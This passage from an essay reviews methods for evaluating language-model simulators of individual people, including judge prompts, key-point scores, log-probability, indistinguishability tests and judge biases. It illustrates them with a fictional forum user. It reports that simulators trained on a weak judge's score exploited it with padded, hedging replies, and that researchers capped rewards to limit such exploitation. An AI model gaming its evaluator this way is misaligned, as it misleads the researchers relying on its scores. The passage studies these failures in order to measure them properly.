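| Judge prompt for the novels | r\*, d₁, d₂ and d₃ with r | r\* is the option most like r |

The middle row assumes that the candidates are those listed in the main text, though the prompt doesn't specify this. Only the bottom row shows matching back in the strict sense, where the judge assigns the written reply to one of the original options.

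The direction of the comparison can change the result, as it can for the bland reply "Might be a mistake." The distractors for Dorte's item were "Big mistake", "About time" and a complaint about the council. The reply is hesitant, as Dorte was, so under the general prompt a judge could well find it closer to her answer than any distractor is. Under the novels prompt, the judge would probably assign it to "Big mistake", and the model would get no credit.

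Under the novels prompt, the formal reply would get a full point, the same as a perfect copy. Dorte's is the only one of the four options about whether the machines work, so the judge would pick hers. The queue reply is harder to match to an option because its opinion matches "About time" but its style matches Dorte's, and the prompt mentions both style and stance without giving either priority.

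Matching back therefore depends on what other people said. The reply "Both machines worked all week. Close the desk" contradicts Dorte, but it would still match her option best because nobody else mentioned breakdowns. A good reply can also fail if another forum member made nearly the same point as Dorte.

This probably explains an odd pattern in TwinVoice's results. On the five-point scale, models did best on the microblogs, averaging 2.39 to 2.77, compared with 1.47 to 1.67 on Telegram. The order was reversed on matching back, where they scored 24.1 to 38.7 per cent on the microblogs, where guessing would score 25 per cent, and 40.1 to 54.0 per cent on Telegram. Many microblog replies are short bursts of enthusiasm about an actor or a film. A model can easily write something similar and get a 3, but its reply will resemble other fans' replies about as much as the target person's.

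### Counting key points

Wu and colleagues break the comparison into smaller steps. Their judge picks out one to three key points from the real reply and gives each a value mᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well the model's reply reflects it. The average of these values is the coverage, C. The judge then sets a penalty P, also between 0 and 1, for irrelevant, unsupported or conflicting content. The score is

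Score = max(0, C − P)

Dorte's answer makes two key points, that both machines had broken down and that she will decide once they have worked for a month. A judge might give the formal reply 0.4 for its vague doubt about reliability and 0.7 for the trial period. These average 0.55, and a penalty of 0.1 lowers the score to 0.45. The queue reply makes neither point, so it scores 0.

Even a fairly good reply can score 0. A reply saying that a machine might eat your card expresses Dorte's distrust, so it might get 0.4 for the first point and 0 for the second, giving a coverage of 0.2. A penalty of 0.2 for the imagined mishap then reduces the score to 0. The same reply would probably get a 3 on TwinVoice's scale.

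Replies lose points for extra material, so the best simulator's replies, which averaged 13.2 out of 100, may have contained much more than 13 per cent of what people had said.

The simulator's scores also varied widely by kind of text. It scored 25.6 on Reddit threads about personal problems, 18.5 on book reviews, 12.6 on political blogs, 9.6 on news comments, 6.7 on emails and 6.1 on chats with AI assistants. In the Reddit threads, people say whether the original poster behaved badly, which leaves only a few positions to take, whereas someone chatting with an assistant can ask about anything next.

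Wu and colleagues also had the judge score one aspect at a time. On the Reddit threads, the simulator scored 49.9 for matching the person's stance but only 20.4 for matching their communication, which covers tone and how people structure what they say, such as whether they argue from evidence or from a personal story.

The simulator's training favours this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write replies and to describe the person's stance, emotions, goals and so on. A judge rewarded the model when these descriptions agreed with the real reply. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the real replies word by word, lowered the average from 9.5 to 6.5. The fine-tuned models picked up people's tone but wrote too much and often took the opposite side. The queue reply had the same fault, and the key-point score gives no credit for voice alone.

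### Asking the people themselves

Wu and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, to recruit the 111 people who compared simulated replies with their own. Their profiles consisted of their answers to questions about their background, values and way of communicating. Each participant wrote at least 40 words in reply to one of 79 Reddit posts and then saw three simulated replies in random order. One came from the trained simulator, one from the untrained Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, and one from a version trained only on the score for the whole reply.

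Participants rated how similar each model's reply was to their own, from 1 to 10. The trained simulator averaged 6.5 and wrote the most similar reply for 41.4 per cent of participants, against 30.6 for the untrained model and 27.9 for the other version. The paper's introduction gives 55.9 per cent as the share of participants who called the trained simulator's reply at least "mostly similar" to their own, but the results section gives 68.6. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because it corresponds to 62 of the 111 participants, while no whole number of them gives 68.6 per cent.

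The better of the other two models reached 45.0 per cent by the same standard, so much of the similarity didn't depend on the special training. It may not have depended much on the person either. In one post, a father cancels a family holiday because his stepdaughters hid his daughter's passport to make her stay home and babysit. Most people would probably side with him, and a model could guess that without a profile. The study didn't include replies simulated from another participant's profile, which would have shown how much the right profile contributed.

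Still, asking people directly can show that they might have written something even when it has nothing in common with what they did write, which no comparison of texts can do. For example, Dorte could say yes if researchers showed her the question about repairs in January and asked whether she might have posted it.

### Shared words and similar meanings

BLEU-1, one of the older automatic measures, is the share of the model's words that also occur in the real reply, reduced if the model's reply is shorter. The formal reply shares three of its 15 words with Dorte's answer ("of", "machines" and "a"), and the queue reply shares three of its 14 ("of", "on" and "machines"). After the reduction, both score about 17 out of 100, although they take opposite views. The seven models tested in TwinVoice had average scores between 15.3 and 19.1.

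The measure can be far too high or far too low. The response "Both machines were working on Tuesday. Ask me again when they've been broken for a month" reverses the meaning of Dorte's answer but scores 76. If Dorte answered again two weeks later with "The left one has behaved since Monday. The right one still won't take coins", she would score 0, because her two answers share no words. METEOR, a related measure, also counts synonyms, but it wouldn't help here.

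Embeddings capture more of the meaning, so paraphrases score higher. But any two replies to the same post are already similar in topic. In Wu and colleagues' study, training raised the embedding similarity to the real replies from 42.5, for the untrained model that reasons first, to 45.7. The key-point score rose from 8.4 to 13.2, a much larger relative gain.

BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, hardly distinguishes the models tested in TwinVoice, whose averages run from 75.8 to 76.9. The source of the text made far more difference, with scores of about 63 on the microblogs and 84 on the novels. This gap probably has more to do with the microblogs being in Chinese and the novels in English than with how well the models simulated anyone.

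### The probability of the real reply

It is possible to test a model without looking at anything it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can feed it the real reply token by token and record how likely it found each one. For a reply with tokens w₁, …, wₙ, the average log-probability is

(1/n) Σₜ log p(wₜ | H, s, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The closer this is to zero, the better the model predicted the reply. The method needs no judge, and a model still gets partial credit if it preferred another plausible reply. Suppose Dorte is equally likely to give any of four answers. A model that knows this gives each a probability of a quarter, so its log-probability over the whole reply is −log 4, or about −1.39, whichever she chooses. If it had to write one answer for a judge to compare with hers, it would miss three times out of four. On average, a model gets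 its best log-probability by reporting the true probabilities, as with the Brier score for survey answers.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, tested the effects of training a model on this measure or on a judge's scores. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B to write the next turn in everyday conversations between two unnamed speakers, so the model had no particular person to simulate. For some copies, the reward was a judge's score for how similar the reply was in meaning to the real turn and how much of the real turn's information it contained. Other copies learned to raise the probability of the real turn. Two annotators then compared 100 turns from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were real, and chose the more appropriate turn in each pair.

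| Training | Average log-probability of the real turn | Wins against the real turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Probability of real turns | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real turns, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

If these figures are natural logarithms per token, the untrained model gave each real token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 3 per cent, and the best model gave it 29 per cent. With 200 judgements each, the 2.5-point difference in wins between the two models trained on real turns is too small to show that either is better.

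Training models on a judge's score raised that score to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, but neither model won a single comparison with a real turn. The models wrote long, overly polite replies, repeated details from the conversation, and sometimes put several alternative replies in brackets. Listing alternatives raises the chance of matching the real speaker's point, much as Dorte's simulator could by mentioning every objection she might have. The judge was as small as the model being trained, and Gandhi and colleagues report that a much stronger judge was harder to exploit.

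The −10.2 probably makes the model with reasoning look worse than it is. When a model reasons first, researchers sample its reasoning several times, record the log-probability of the real turn after each sample, and average the results. This average can be far too low. Suppose the real turn has a probability of 0.1 after half of the samples and 0.00001 after the other half. Its overall probability is then about 0.05, which has a logarithm of −3.0, but the average of the two logarithms is −6.9. The error will be largest for a model whose reasoning settles on one long, polite reply. The −4.4 figure doesn't have this problem, and it is still worse than the untrained model's.

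Supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the key-point score in Wu and colleagues' study, raised both the log-probability and the share of wins here (the second row). The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and texts differ, but they are consistent with the difference between the measures. Learning to predict real replies teaches a model how people write, which matters much more for the probability of each word than for agreement with the person's main points.

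Log-probability also has weaknesses. Every token counts equally, so an unusual spelling or place name can lower a model's score as much as a wrong opinion. Nobody could know that the machines broke down on a Tuesday, and a model that gives all seven days equal probability loses 1.95 on that word alone. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so their per-token averages are hard to compare. And researchers need the probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

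For a particular person, the change in log-probability is more informative than its level. Researchers can calculate it with and without the history and subtract:

log p(r\* | H, s) − log p(r\* | s)

The penalty for "Tuesday" largely cancels out, because Dorte's old posts don't make the word any easier to predict. The remaining score measures how much more likely her real answer became once the model had read those posts. It is the logarithm of the ratio p/q from the multiple-choice test, with the model's prediction for an unknown writer standing in for people in general.

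### Telling the person from the model

All the measures so far use the person's real reply as the target for the model to match. In an indistinguishability test, a judge instead sees both replies and has to decide which one the person wrote.

In the version by Wang and colleagues, the judge gives each reply up to one point for addressing the right part of the conversation, one for having a purpose that suits the person, and one for style and length. It then deducts points for copying, mixing up who said what, attacking a claim nobody made, and sounding like a chatbot. The difference between the real reply's total and the model's becomes a rating from 1 to 7. A 1 means the judge is certain the real reply is the person's, a 4 means it can't tell, and a 7 means it is certain the model's reply is the person's.

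Suppose Dorte's real answer gets 2.7 points. The formal reply might get 0.8 for its target, 0.6 for its purpose and 0.1 for its style, minus 0.3 for sounding like a chatbot. Its total of 1.2 is 1.5 points behind the real answer, so it is rated 2. The queue reply might get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 for the same three qualities. Its total of 2.5 is 0.2 points behind, so it is rated 4. The queue reply passes the test even though it takes the wrong side, because nothing in Dorte's old posts shows where she stands on ticket offices.

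A plausible reply that the person didn't give, such as the question about January, can still pass the test. The test can go wrong because real replies often contain details from the writer's life, like the breakdown on Tuesday, that can give them away. A model can compete by making up details, such as the queue of eleven on Friday, which helps its reply pass. The key-point score discourages this, because unsupported details raise the penalty.

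### Training for similarity or for indistinguishability

Wang and colleagues built this test to train simulators and to compare this training with other methods. They used chats with AI assistants from 1,288 users and Reddit discussions from 1,282 users, and tested on users who weren't in the training data. All their simulators started from the same copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on real replies. They then trained one on similarity to the real reply, using a score adapted from Wu and colleagues, another on the log-probability of the real reply, and a third on the rating from the indistinguishability test. They capped the third simulator's reward at a rating of 5, because a simulator whose replies seem much more like the person than the person's real replies is probably exploiting the judge.

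Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played no part in the training, then judged the results. The simulator trained for indistinguishability was the hardest to tell from real people in both settings, by a wide margin on chats. Training for similarity did not significantly improve the fine-tuned starting point's performance on the indistinguishability test. The two kinds of training did about equally well on similarity. GPT-5's long replies did well on similarity on Reddit, but they did little better than the untrained Qwen3-8B's on indistinguishability because they read like an assistant's.

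The researchers also recruited 360 people on Prolific, a platform for study participants. Each person read the histories of ten users and, for each user, chose between a real and a simulated reply. The table gives the share of choices that went to the simulated reply, so a perfect simulator would score about 50 per cent. The margins of error are about 5 or 6 points.

| Training | Chats | Reddit |
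|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real replies | 49% | 41% |
| Then similarity | 50% | 52% |
| Then indistinguishability | 57% | 50% |

Human judges partly disagreed with the automatic judge. When people judged the Reddit replies, training for similarity helped about as much as training for indistinguishability, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The claim that matching content doesn't make replies more convincing therefore holds for the chats but not for human judgments of Reddit replies.

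On chats, people chose the simulated reply 57 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the real one. This is the highest score in the table, but higher isn't always better. It means people could still tell the two apart to some extent, but mistook the simulated reply for the real one. One likely reason is that real users of chat assistants often change the subject abruptly, so a simulated reply that politely follows up on the last answer looks more like what people expect of a user.

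Training for log-probability did worse than both alternatives in Wang and colleagues' study, whereas Gandhi and colleagues had found it far better than training on a judge's score. Several differences could explain this. Wang and colleagues left out the part of the earlier method that trains the model directly on the real reply. Their training judge was over a hundred times larger than the earlier study's, their simulators had already learned from real replies before being trained on the judge's scores, and they deducted points for replies of the wrong length. These precautions probably prevented much of the rambling that had ruined the judge-trained models in the earlier study. The two results suggest that training on a judge's score can work, but only with a good judge and a model that already writes like a person.

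Another experiment in the study shows that a simulator may need little information about a person to score well on indistinguishability. A simulator that received only a short summary of someone's habits did about as well on the test as one that also had the person's history. However, the replies written from the summary alone were less similar to what people actually said. Two lines are enough to describe Dorte's bluntness and her habit of counting things, and these traits do much to make a reply look like hers.

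### Scores without a real reply

Sometimes a simulated conversation has no real counterpart, so there is no real reply to compare with the model's. Eval4Sim, a framework by Bao and colleagues, works for such conversations. It needs only a description of each speaker and a collection of human conversations to use as the standard.

One part uses authorship verification to test whether speakers have a recognisable style. A program takes two texts and estimates whether the same speaker produced both. It breaks each text into overlapping sequences of four characters, gives more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts, and measures how similar the two weighted sets are. If a simulator gives its characters distinct styles, texts by the same speaker will be more similar than texts by different speakers.

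The program compares simulated texts only with each other. A simulated Dorte who starts every post with "Listen, folks" would be very consistent but nothing like the real Dorte. To test a simulator of a real person, researchers would have to compare its output with that person's own writing. They would also need plenty of text, because four-character sequences reflect topic as well as style. Dorte's old posts are about a library, a cycle lane and a bus, so even her real answer about ticket machines shares few sequences with them, and the program could easily attribute it to someone else.

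Another part tests whether the conversation reveals the speaker's traits. The program uses the speaker's description as a search query and has to find the matching conversation among up to 1,000 others. A third part checks whether each turn follows from the last and whether speakers contradict their descriptions or themselves, using a model that labels pairs of sentences as agreeing, neutral or contradictory.

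For style and naturalness, Bao and colleagues convert the raw score x into a similarity to the human score h:

Similarity = 1 − |x − h| / h

If people score 0.60, simulators that score 0.54 and 0.66 both get 0.90. The search test uses a different formula for the same purpose. A simulator can therefore lose points for being too recognisable, as the small Qwen3-1.7B did on style, or for having speakers announce their traits at every turn. The 57 per cent in the test with human judges would count as a deviation under a rule like this.

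The standard for comparison was PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people play a character from a short assigned description, such as someone who has a turtle named Timothy. None of the ten simulated collections was close to it on every measure. Qwen3-14B came first on style, with 0.976, but ninth on naturalness, with 0.892. Qwen3-30B had the best overall score, 0.951, although it was only sixth on style. These scores describe whole collections, so a high score doesn't show that any single speaker is a good likeness. The people in PersonaChat were also playing a part, so they may have revealed more about their assigned traits than people normally reveal about themselves.

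Checking replies against a description of the person can also misjudge bland replies and exceptions. "Good question, hard to say" passes because it contradicts nothing in any description of Dorte. But if she is described as distrusting new technology, and one day she writes in favour of the machines, the program will mark her own words as a contradiction.

Wang and colleagues encountered this kind of problem when they had a judge rate replies without knowing which were real. Half of the rating was for how closely a reply engaged with the conversation, and half was for how well it fitted the user's earlier behaviour. On the chats, the large Qwen3.5-397B scored highest, followed by the simulator trained for indistinguishability, and both scored higher than the real users. Once a simulator scores higher than the real users, further increases in its score are no longer evidence that it resembles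 them more closely.

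## How far the judge can be trusted

If the judge scores replies wrongly, the evaluation of the simulator will be wrong too. Suppose GPT-5 gives the formal reply about Dorte's ticket office a 2. It might give the same reply a 3 on another run, and people who read the same two texts might disagree with the 2. Even if they agree, they could all be wrong about how close the reply is to something Dorte would write, since none of them has met her. Researchers have to check separately whether the judge is consistent, whether it agrees with human raters, and whether its scores reflect how the person would write, because a judge can pass one of these checks and fail another.

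### Giving the same score twice

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers to general questions from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times, and nine people scored the answers too. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of answers, and Qwen for 92.3 per cent. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the people's average. Llama was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate, scoring answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen.

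Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The judges are small, though, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the low correlations are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 judges a forum reply. The study does show that getting the same score on repeated runs is little evidence that the score is right, because a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same output whenever it gets the same input.

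A judge's results can also change with things that shouldn't matter. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, tested judges on whether a reply fits a described personality. Changing the temperature or moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale changed the results noticeably, and the choice of judge could change them drastically. With the same instructions, Qwen2.5 scored the right reply above both wrong ones in 36.5 per cent of the hardest cases, Mistral in 20.0 per cent and Llama-3.1 in 3.9 per cent. Stronger judges differ too. In InterviewSim, two of them gave the same written answers average scores more than a point apart. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared.

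### Agreeing with people

Two statistics appear in most comparisons between judges and people. Cohen's kappa is for choices between categories. If pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Cohen's kappa, κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is used for scores. It is 1 if two raters put the replies in the same order, even if one always scores them a point lower, so it doesn't show whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient.

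To check GPT-5 as a judge for TwinVoice, Du and colleagues had three annotators do 50 items of each judging task.

| Task | GPT-5 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among four replies (κ) | 0.646 | 0.673 |
| Scoring from 1 to 5 (ρ) | 0.591 | 0.605 |

If the four options came up equally often, these kappas correspond to agreement on about 73 and 75 per cent of items. GPT-5 looks almost as good as a person, but estimates from 50 items are imprecise. For a single pair of raters, a 95 per cent interval would be about 0.48 to 0.81 for the judge's kappa and 0.37 to 0.75 for its rank correlation. Averaging over three annotators narrows these ranges somewhat, but the judge could still be clearly worse than a person, or better. Du and colleagues do not report agreement separately for microblogs, Telegram and novels, although the simulators' scores differed greatly between them.

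Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is also a lower standard than it sounds. Suppose each annotator's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise. If two annotators correlate at 0.605, a judge that always gave the shared opinion would correlate with each of them at √0.605, or about 0.78. GPT-5, at 0.591, is about as good as one more annotator and well short of the average of a large panel.

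The same reasoning explains how a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and two models judged which of two chat systems a user would find more satisfying. On average, people agreed with the models in 59.0 per cent of ratings and with each other in 47.4 per cent. The models may just have given the most common opinion more often than any one person did, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they understood users better than people did.

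Agreement also depends on what the judge assesses. Before training their dialogue models, Gandhi and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings with human annotations of 50 samples. The correlations were above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and for how much of the information a reply contained, but only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style. With so few samples, the true correlation for intention could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.56. If the pattern is real, judges are least reliable on intention and style, the qualities that make a reply sound like Dorte.

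*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and model ratings on every criterion, and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable. That conclusion is too strong, because the test it rests on only failed to find a significant difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The correlations also hardly vary between criteria, which is a little suspicious. People and models may both have formed one overall impression and used it to score every criterion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on model judges by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, describes this problem in models, which often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

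### Whether the raters are right

Chehbouni and colleagues also argue that checking a judge against human raters is only as reliable as the raters' own judgements. In persona tests, the raters are usually strangers to the target person, and TwinVoice's annotators sometimes agreed on a wrong microblog reply.

This matters less for the scores from 1 to 5, where the rater has the real reply to compare against. A rater can tell a remark about a queue from a remark about broken machines without knowing Dorte. The annotators' agreement with GPT-5 is therefore fair evidence that it compares two texts much as careful readers do, but not evidence about what else Dorte might have said, such as the question about repairs in January.

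*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether models could tell who was speaking, a question whose right answer doesn't depend on raters' opinions. The model read two turns of dialogue from a novel, a Chinese screenplay or an instructional video and chose the second speaker from four or five described candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 68.8 per cent right, and people got 90.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models weren't yet fit to judge role-play, because a judge has to be able to tell who is speaking before it can tell how well someone plays the part.

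The test was by design harder for models than for people, because Zhou and colleagues kept only items on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right speaker no more than 50 per cent confidence. That left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items. If Gemini had got 95 per cent of the discarded items right, its accuracy on the whole pool would have been about 88 per cent. The models are also more than a year old, so the 69 per cent doesn't show how well judges in late 2026 would do. Identifying a speaker matters mainly for judges that compare a reply with someone's history, since a judge that compares it with the real reply doesn't need to know who wrote either.

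Wang and colleagues have newer evidence from their indistinguishability test, in which one of the two replies really is the target person's. For 50 people in each setting, they compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts with the majority vote of about six annotators. In most comparisons, Claude found the real reply at least as often as the annotators did. The comparison favours Claude somewhat, because they left out the cases in which Claude couldn't tell but included the annotators' guesses, since the annotators had to choose every time.

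A judge could always pick the real reply by recognising machine-written text, even if it had little information about the person. To rule this out, researchers could also show it Dorte's reply next to a neighbour's and ask which is hers.

A judge can likewise be right about people in general but wrong about a specific person. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a judge that scores how much a message looks like one from a real user, based on how short and informal it is and how gradually it gives information. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.800, and it preferred a synthetic message to a real one in only 12 per cent of pairs.

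They then adjusted a simulator's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a direction associated with users. This raised the judge's scores for single messages. In simulated tutoring sessions, however, the adjustment exaggerated the intended behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users, and Jeong and colleagues warn that it may override individual profiles. A simulated Dorte could become blunter and more like a typical forum user, but less like Dorte.

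### Nearly in character

Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether a judge can tell a fitting case from near misses, which is harder than rejecting a reply that is plainly wrong for someone. They used generated dialogues whose speakers are high or low on one of the Big Five traits. Each group has one fitting case and two near misses, and the judge scores each case separately from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 scored the fitting case above both near misses in only 44.6 per cent of groups.

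Ties account for part of this result, because a tie counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 scored 78.9 per cent on a second measure, which compares the fitting case with one near miss at a time and gives half a point for a tie. Without any ties, a judge with that score would have to rate the fitting case above both near misses in at least 57.8 per cent of groups (2 × 78.9 − 100). GPT-5.4 did so in 44.6 per cent, so it must have tied the fitting case with a near miss in at least 26 per cent of all groups.

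Some near misses may also be acceptable replies. A near miss either uses a reply written for a different trait or keeps the reply and changes the profile. In a published example, someone warmly thanks a friend for help with a book, saying "I'm overwhelmed with gratitude". This counts as right for a very agreeable person and wrong for a very neurotic one (someone prone to stress and worry). But the Big Five are separate traits, so a person can be both very agreeable and very neurotic, and nothing in the reply rules out an anxious writer. A judge that gives the reply a 4 for both profiles has arguably made no mistake.

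Li, Wei and colleagues had three graduate students rate 50 of the hard groups. The fitting cases averaged 4.21 and the near misses 2.24, so most near misses look wrong to people. But the students rated the fitting case above both near misses in only 75.0 per cent of groups, compared with 98.0 per cent on an easier test that swaps a trait for its opposite. A fair standard for a judge on the hard groups is therefore about 75 per cent. That figure is uncertain because it equals 37.5 of the 50 groups, which can't be a simple count, and the students may have received half credit for ties when the models did not. The results also don't separate the two kinds of near miss, so it is unclear whether the changed profiles caused most of the students' errors.

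The study's own method, PRISM, asks narrower questions. It takes three aspects of a reply in turn: what the speaker is trying to do, how they treat the other person, and how they word things. For each aspect d, the judge model receives three labels: fits the profile, unclear, or doesn't fit. PRISM doesn't ask for a score. It reads off the probability q that the model assigns to "fits" and averages the three:

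Score = (q₁ + q₂ + q₃) / 3

| Who judged | Above both near misses | One near miss at a time, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4, one overall score | 44.6% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5, one overall score | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1, one overall score | 3.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1, PRISM | 60.3% | 75.9% |

PRISM helped the small judges a lot, but the first column overstates the gain because averages of probabilities almost never tie, while whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often do. Qwen with PRISM beats GPT-5.4 by 24 points in the first column but by only 2 in the second.

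It is also unclear how much dividing the judgment into aspects helped. Qwen reached 61 or 62 per cent in the first column with any one aspect alone, scored by probability. Telling Qwen to think about all three aspects and then give a single score from 1 to 5 lowered its result from 36.5 to 28.4 per cent. Much of the gain may therefore come from using probabilities. Li, Wei and colleagues could have tested this with a judge that gives one overall verdict scored by probability, but they did not include one in their comparison.

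### Length, polish, order and family

A judge that is equally unreliable for every simulator makes the differences between them harder to detect. A bias that favours one simulator's tendencies is a more serious problem.

The best-known judge bias concerns length, and it depends heavily on the scoring rule. A rule that rewards covering the person's points favours long replies, as GPT-5's similarity scores on Reddit suggested. Without that reward, length may hardly matter. Tiwari's judges followed a general guide to quality, and their scores barely correlated with length (0.09 and −0.11). Correcting for length changed their agreement with people by less than 0.03.

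Favoring polished writing is a particular problem when judging persona simulations, because real posts are often rough. Polishing a post like "The 14 was late nine times in March. I wrote them down" wouldn't improve it. Li, Wei and colleagues found that judges often gave high scores to fluent replies that didn't fit the profile. But they didn't vary fluency by itself, so their results don't show that it caused the high scores. Wang and colleagues told their judge not to reward smooth writing unless the person being simulated writes smoothly. A direct test would be to have a model correct the grammar of real replies and see whether their scores rise.

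A related bias favours replies that visibly use what the model knows about someone. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) studied assistants that adapt their answers to a user. People judged the adapted answers no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases, while model judges widely rated them as better. A model judge could similarly overrate a simulated Dorte who mentions the number 14 bus in every reply, though the study looked at assistants' answers rather than simulated people's.

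The order of two replies affects which one a judge prefers, just as the order of lettered options affects which one a model picks. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring either simulator, but the bias still pulls their win rates towards 50 per cent. Suppose a judge picks whichever reply comes first in 20 per cent of pairs and decides the rest correctly. A simulator that should win 70 per cent of the time will win only 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 per cent. Wang and colleagues randomised the order but didn't measure its effect. They could do so by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

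Judges may also favour models related to them, as earlier studies cited by Zhou and colleagues found. In TwinVoice, the judge was GPT-5, and GPT-5-Chat narrowly came first on both judged measures. It scored 48.5 per cent against 47.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 on the choice among four replies, and 2.13 against 2.12 on the five-point scale. Claude had led by five points on multiple choice, which needs no judge. This doesn't show favouritism, since a model can be better at writing replies than at recognising them. But a bias of 0.02 points on the five-point scale would be enough to reverse the order, and the check with human annotators was far too imprecise to detect a bias that small.

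InterviewSim has the same difficulty. Of its three judges, GPT-4o gave the highest scores, and it comes from the same company as the simulator, GPT-4.1. With only one simulator, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-4o favours GPT-4.1 or is lenient in general. Comparing two judges' scores for two simulators would help. Suppose GPT-4o gives GPT-4.1 an average of 3.3 and a Claude simulator 3.1, while a Claude judge gives them 2.2 and 2.3. GPT-4o then favours GPT-4.1 by 0.2 points and the Claude judge favours the Claude simulator by 0.1, a difference of 0.3 points that doesn't depend on how lenient each judge is overall. Human ratings of the same replies would still be needed to show which judge is biased.

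### How uneven errors reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge decides whether each reply is good enough to pass as the target person's. It accepts 85 per cent of the good replies from each of two simulators, A and B. It also accepts 20 per cent of A's bad replies but 30 per cent of B's, perhaps because B writes more smoothly.

| Per 100 replies | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 45 | 40 |
| Good replies accepted | 38.25 | 34 |
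| Bad replies accepted | 11 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 49.25 | 52 |

A is better than B by 5 points, but the judge scores B almost 3 points higher. Testing more replies would make researchers surer of the wrong answer. The usual check wouldn't reveal the error, because this judge is right on 79 per cent of all replies and its kappa is about 0.58.

If g is the share of good replies, a the share of good replies accepted and f the share of bad replies accepted, the judge's score is

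Score = g × a + (1 − g) × f

Solving for g gives the correction:

g = (Score − f) / (a − f)

The corrected score is (49.25 − 20) / (85 − 20), or 45 per cent, for A and (52 − 30) / (85 − 30), or 40 per cent, for B. But the correction works only with separate error rates for each simulator. If the average false-acceptance rate of about 25 per cent is used for both, the corrected scores are 40 per cent for A and 45 per cent for B, and the ranking is still wrong. Researchers who check a judge should therefore report its errors for each simulator, because a single agreement figure, such as TwinVoice's, can't show whether those errors differ.

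### What can be done about it

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents*, the two judges agreed on 74 per cent of pairs, and human raters agreed with their shared verdict 83.2 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. Relying on shared verdicts is useful, but it leaves a quarter of the pairs undecided. Leaving out ties also hides a disagreement, since people called 22 per cent of pairs about equal, while one judge did so for only 0.6 per cent and the other for 7.4 per cent.

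A second judge helps most when its mistakes are different from the first judge's. If two judges are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and make mistakes independently, they are right 94 per cent of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, the second judge adds nothing. Real judges are somewhere in between. Tiwari's two judges correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with people. Zhang and colleagues found that five models largely agreed on which facts about a user were relevant to a request, yet selected 20 to 40 per cent more facts than people did.

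**Human labels.** Researchers can correct the judge's score by having people rate a random sample of each simulator's replies. They subtract the judge's average score on the sample from the people's average, then add the difference to the judge's overall score. In the example, this lowers A's score by an average of 4.25 points and B's by 12, which makes both scores correct on average.

Researchers would still need about 1,260 human labels per simulator for an 80 per cent chance of showing that A is better, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. With human labels alone, they would need about 1,530. The best statistical weighting of the two sources reduces the number to about 1,000, so a judge this inaccurate saves at most roughly a third of the human work.

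Training on human labels can also improve a judge. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect unsupported claims about users, and it did better than much larger models given carefully written instructions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsupported claims it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.726, compared with 0.634 for the best larger model. For the quality of whole replies, judges trained on human ratings correlated only modestly with people's ratings. In both cases the judge learned from strangers' labels, so it could only learn to predict strangers' opinions.

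**Separate scores for separate qualities** show whether a simulator gets Dorte's opinion wrong or just her tone, but they help only if the judge can keep the qualities apart. Li, Wei and colleagues had people mark which aspects of a reply were out of character. In the hard test, the marked aspects included the one PRISM scored lowest for 63.3 per cent of replies. PRISM also needs access to the model's probabilities, and someone has to describe the target person well enough to say what fits, which is easier for "very agreeable" than for Dorte.

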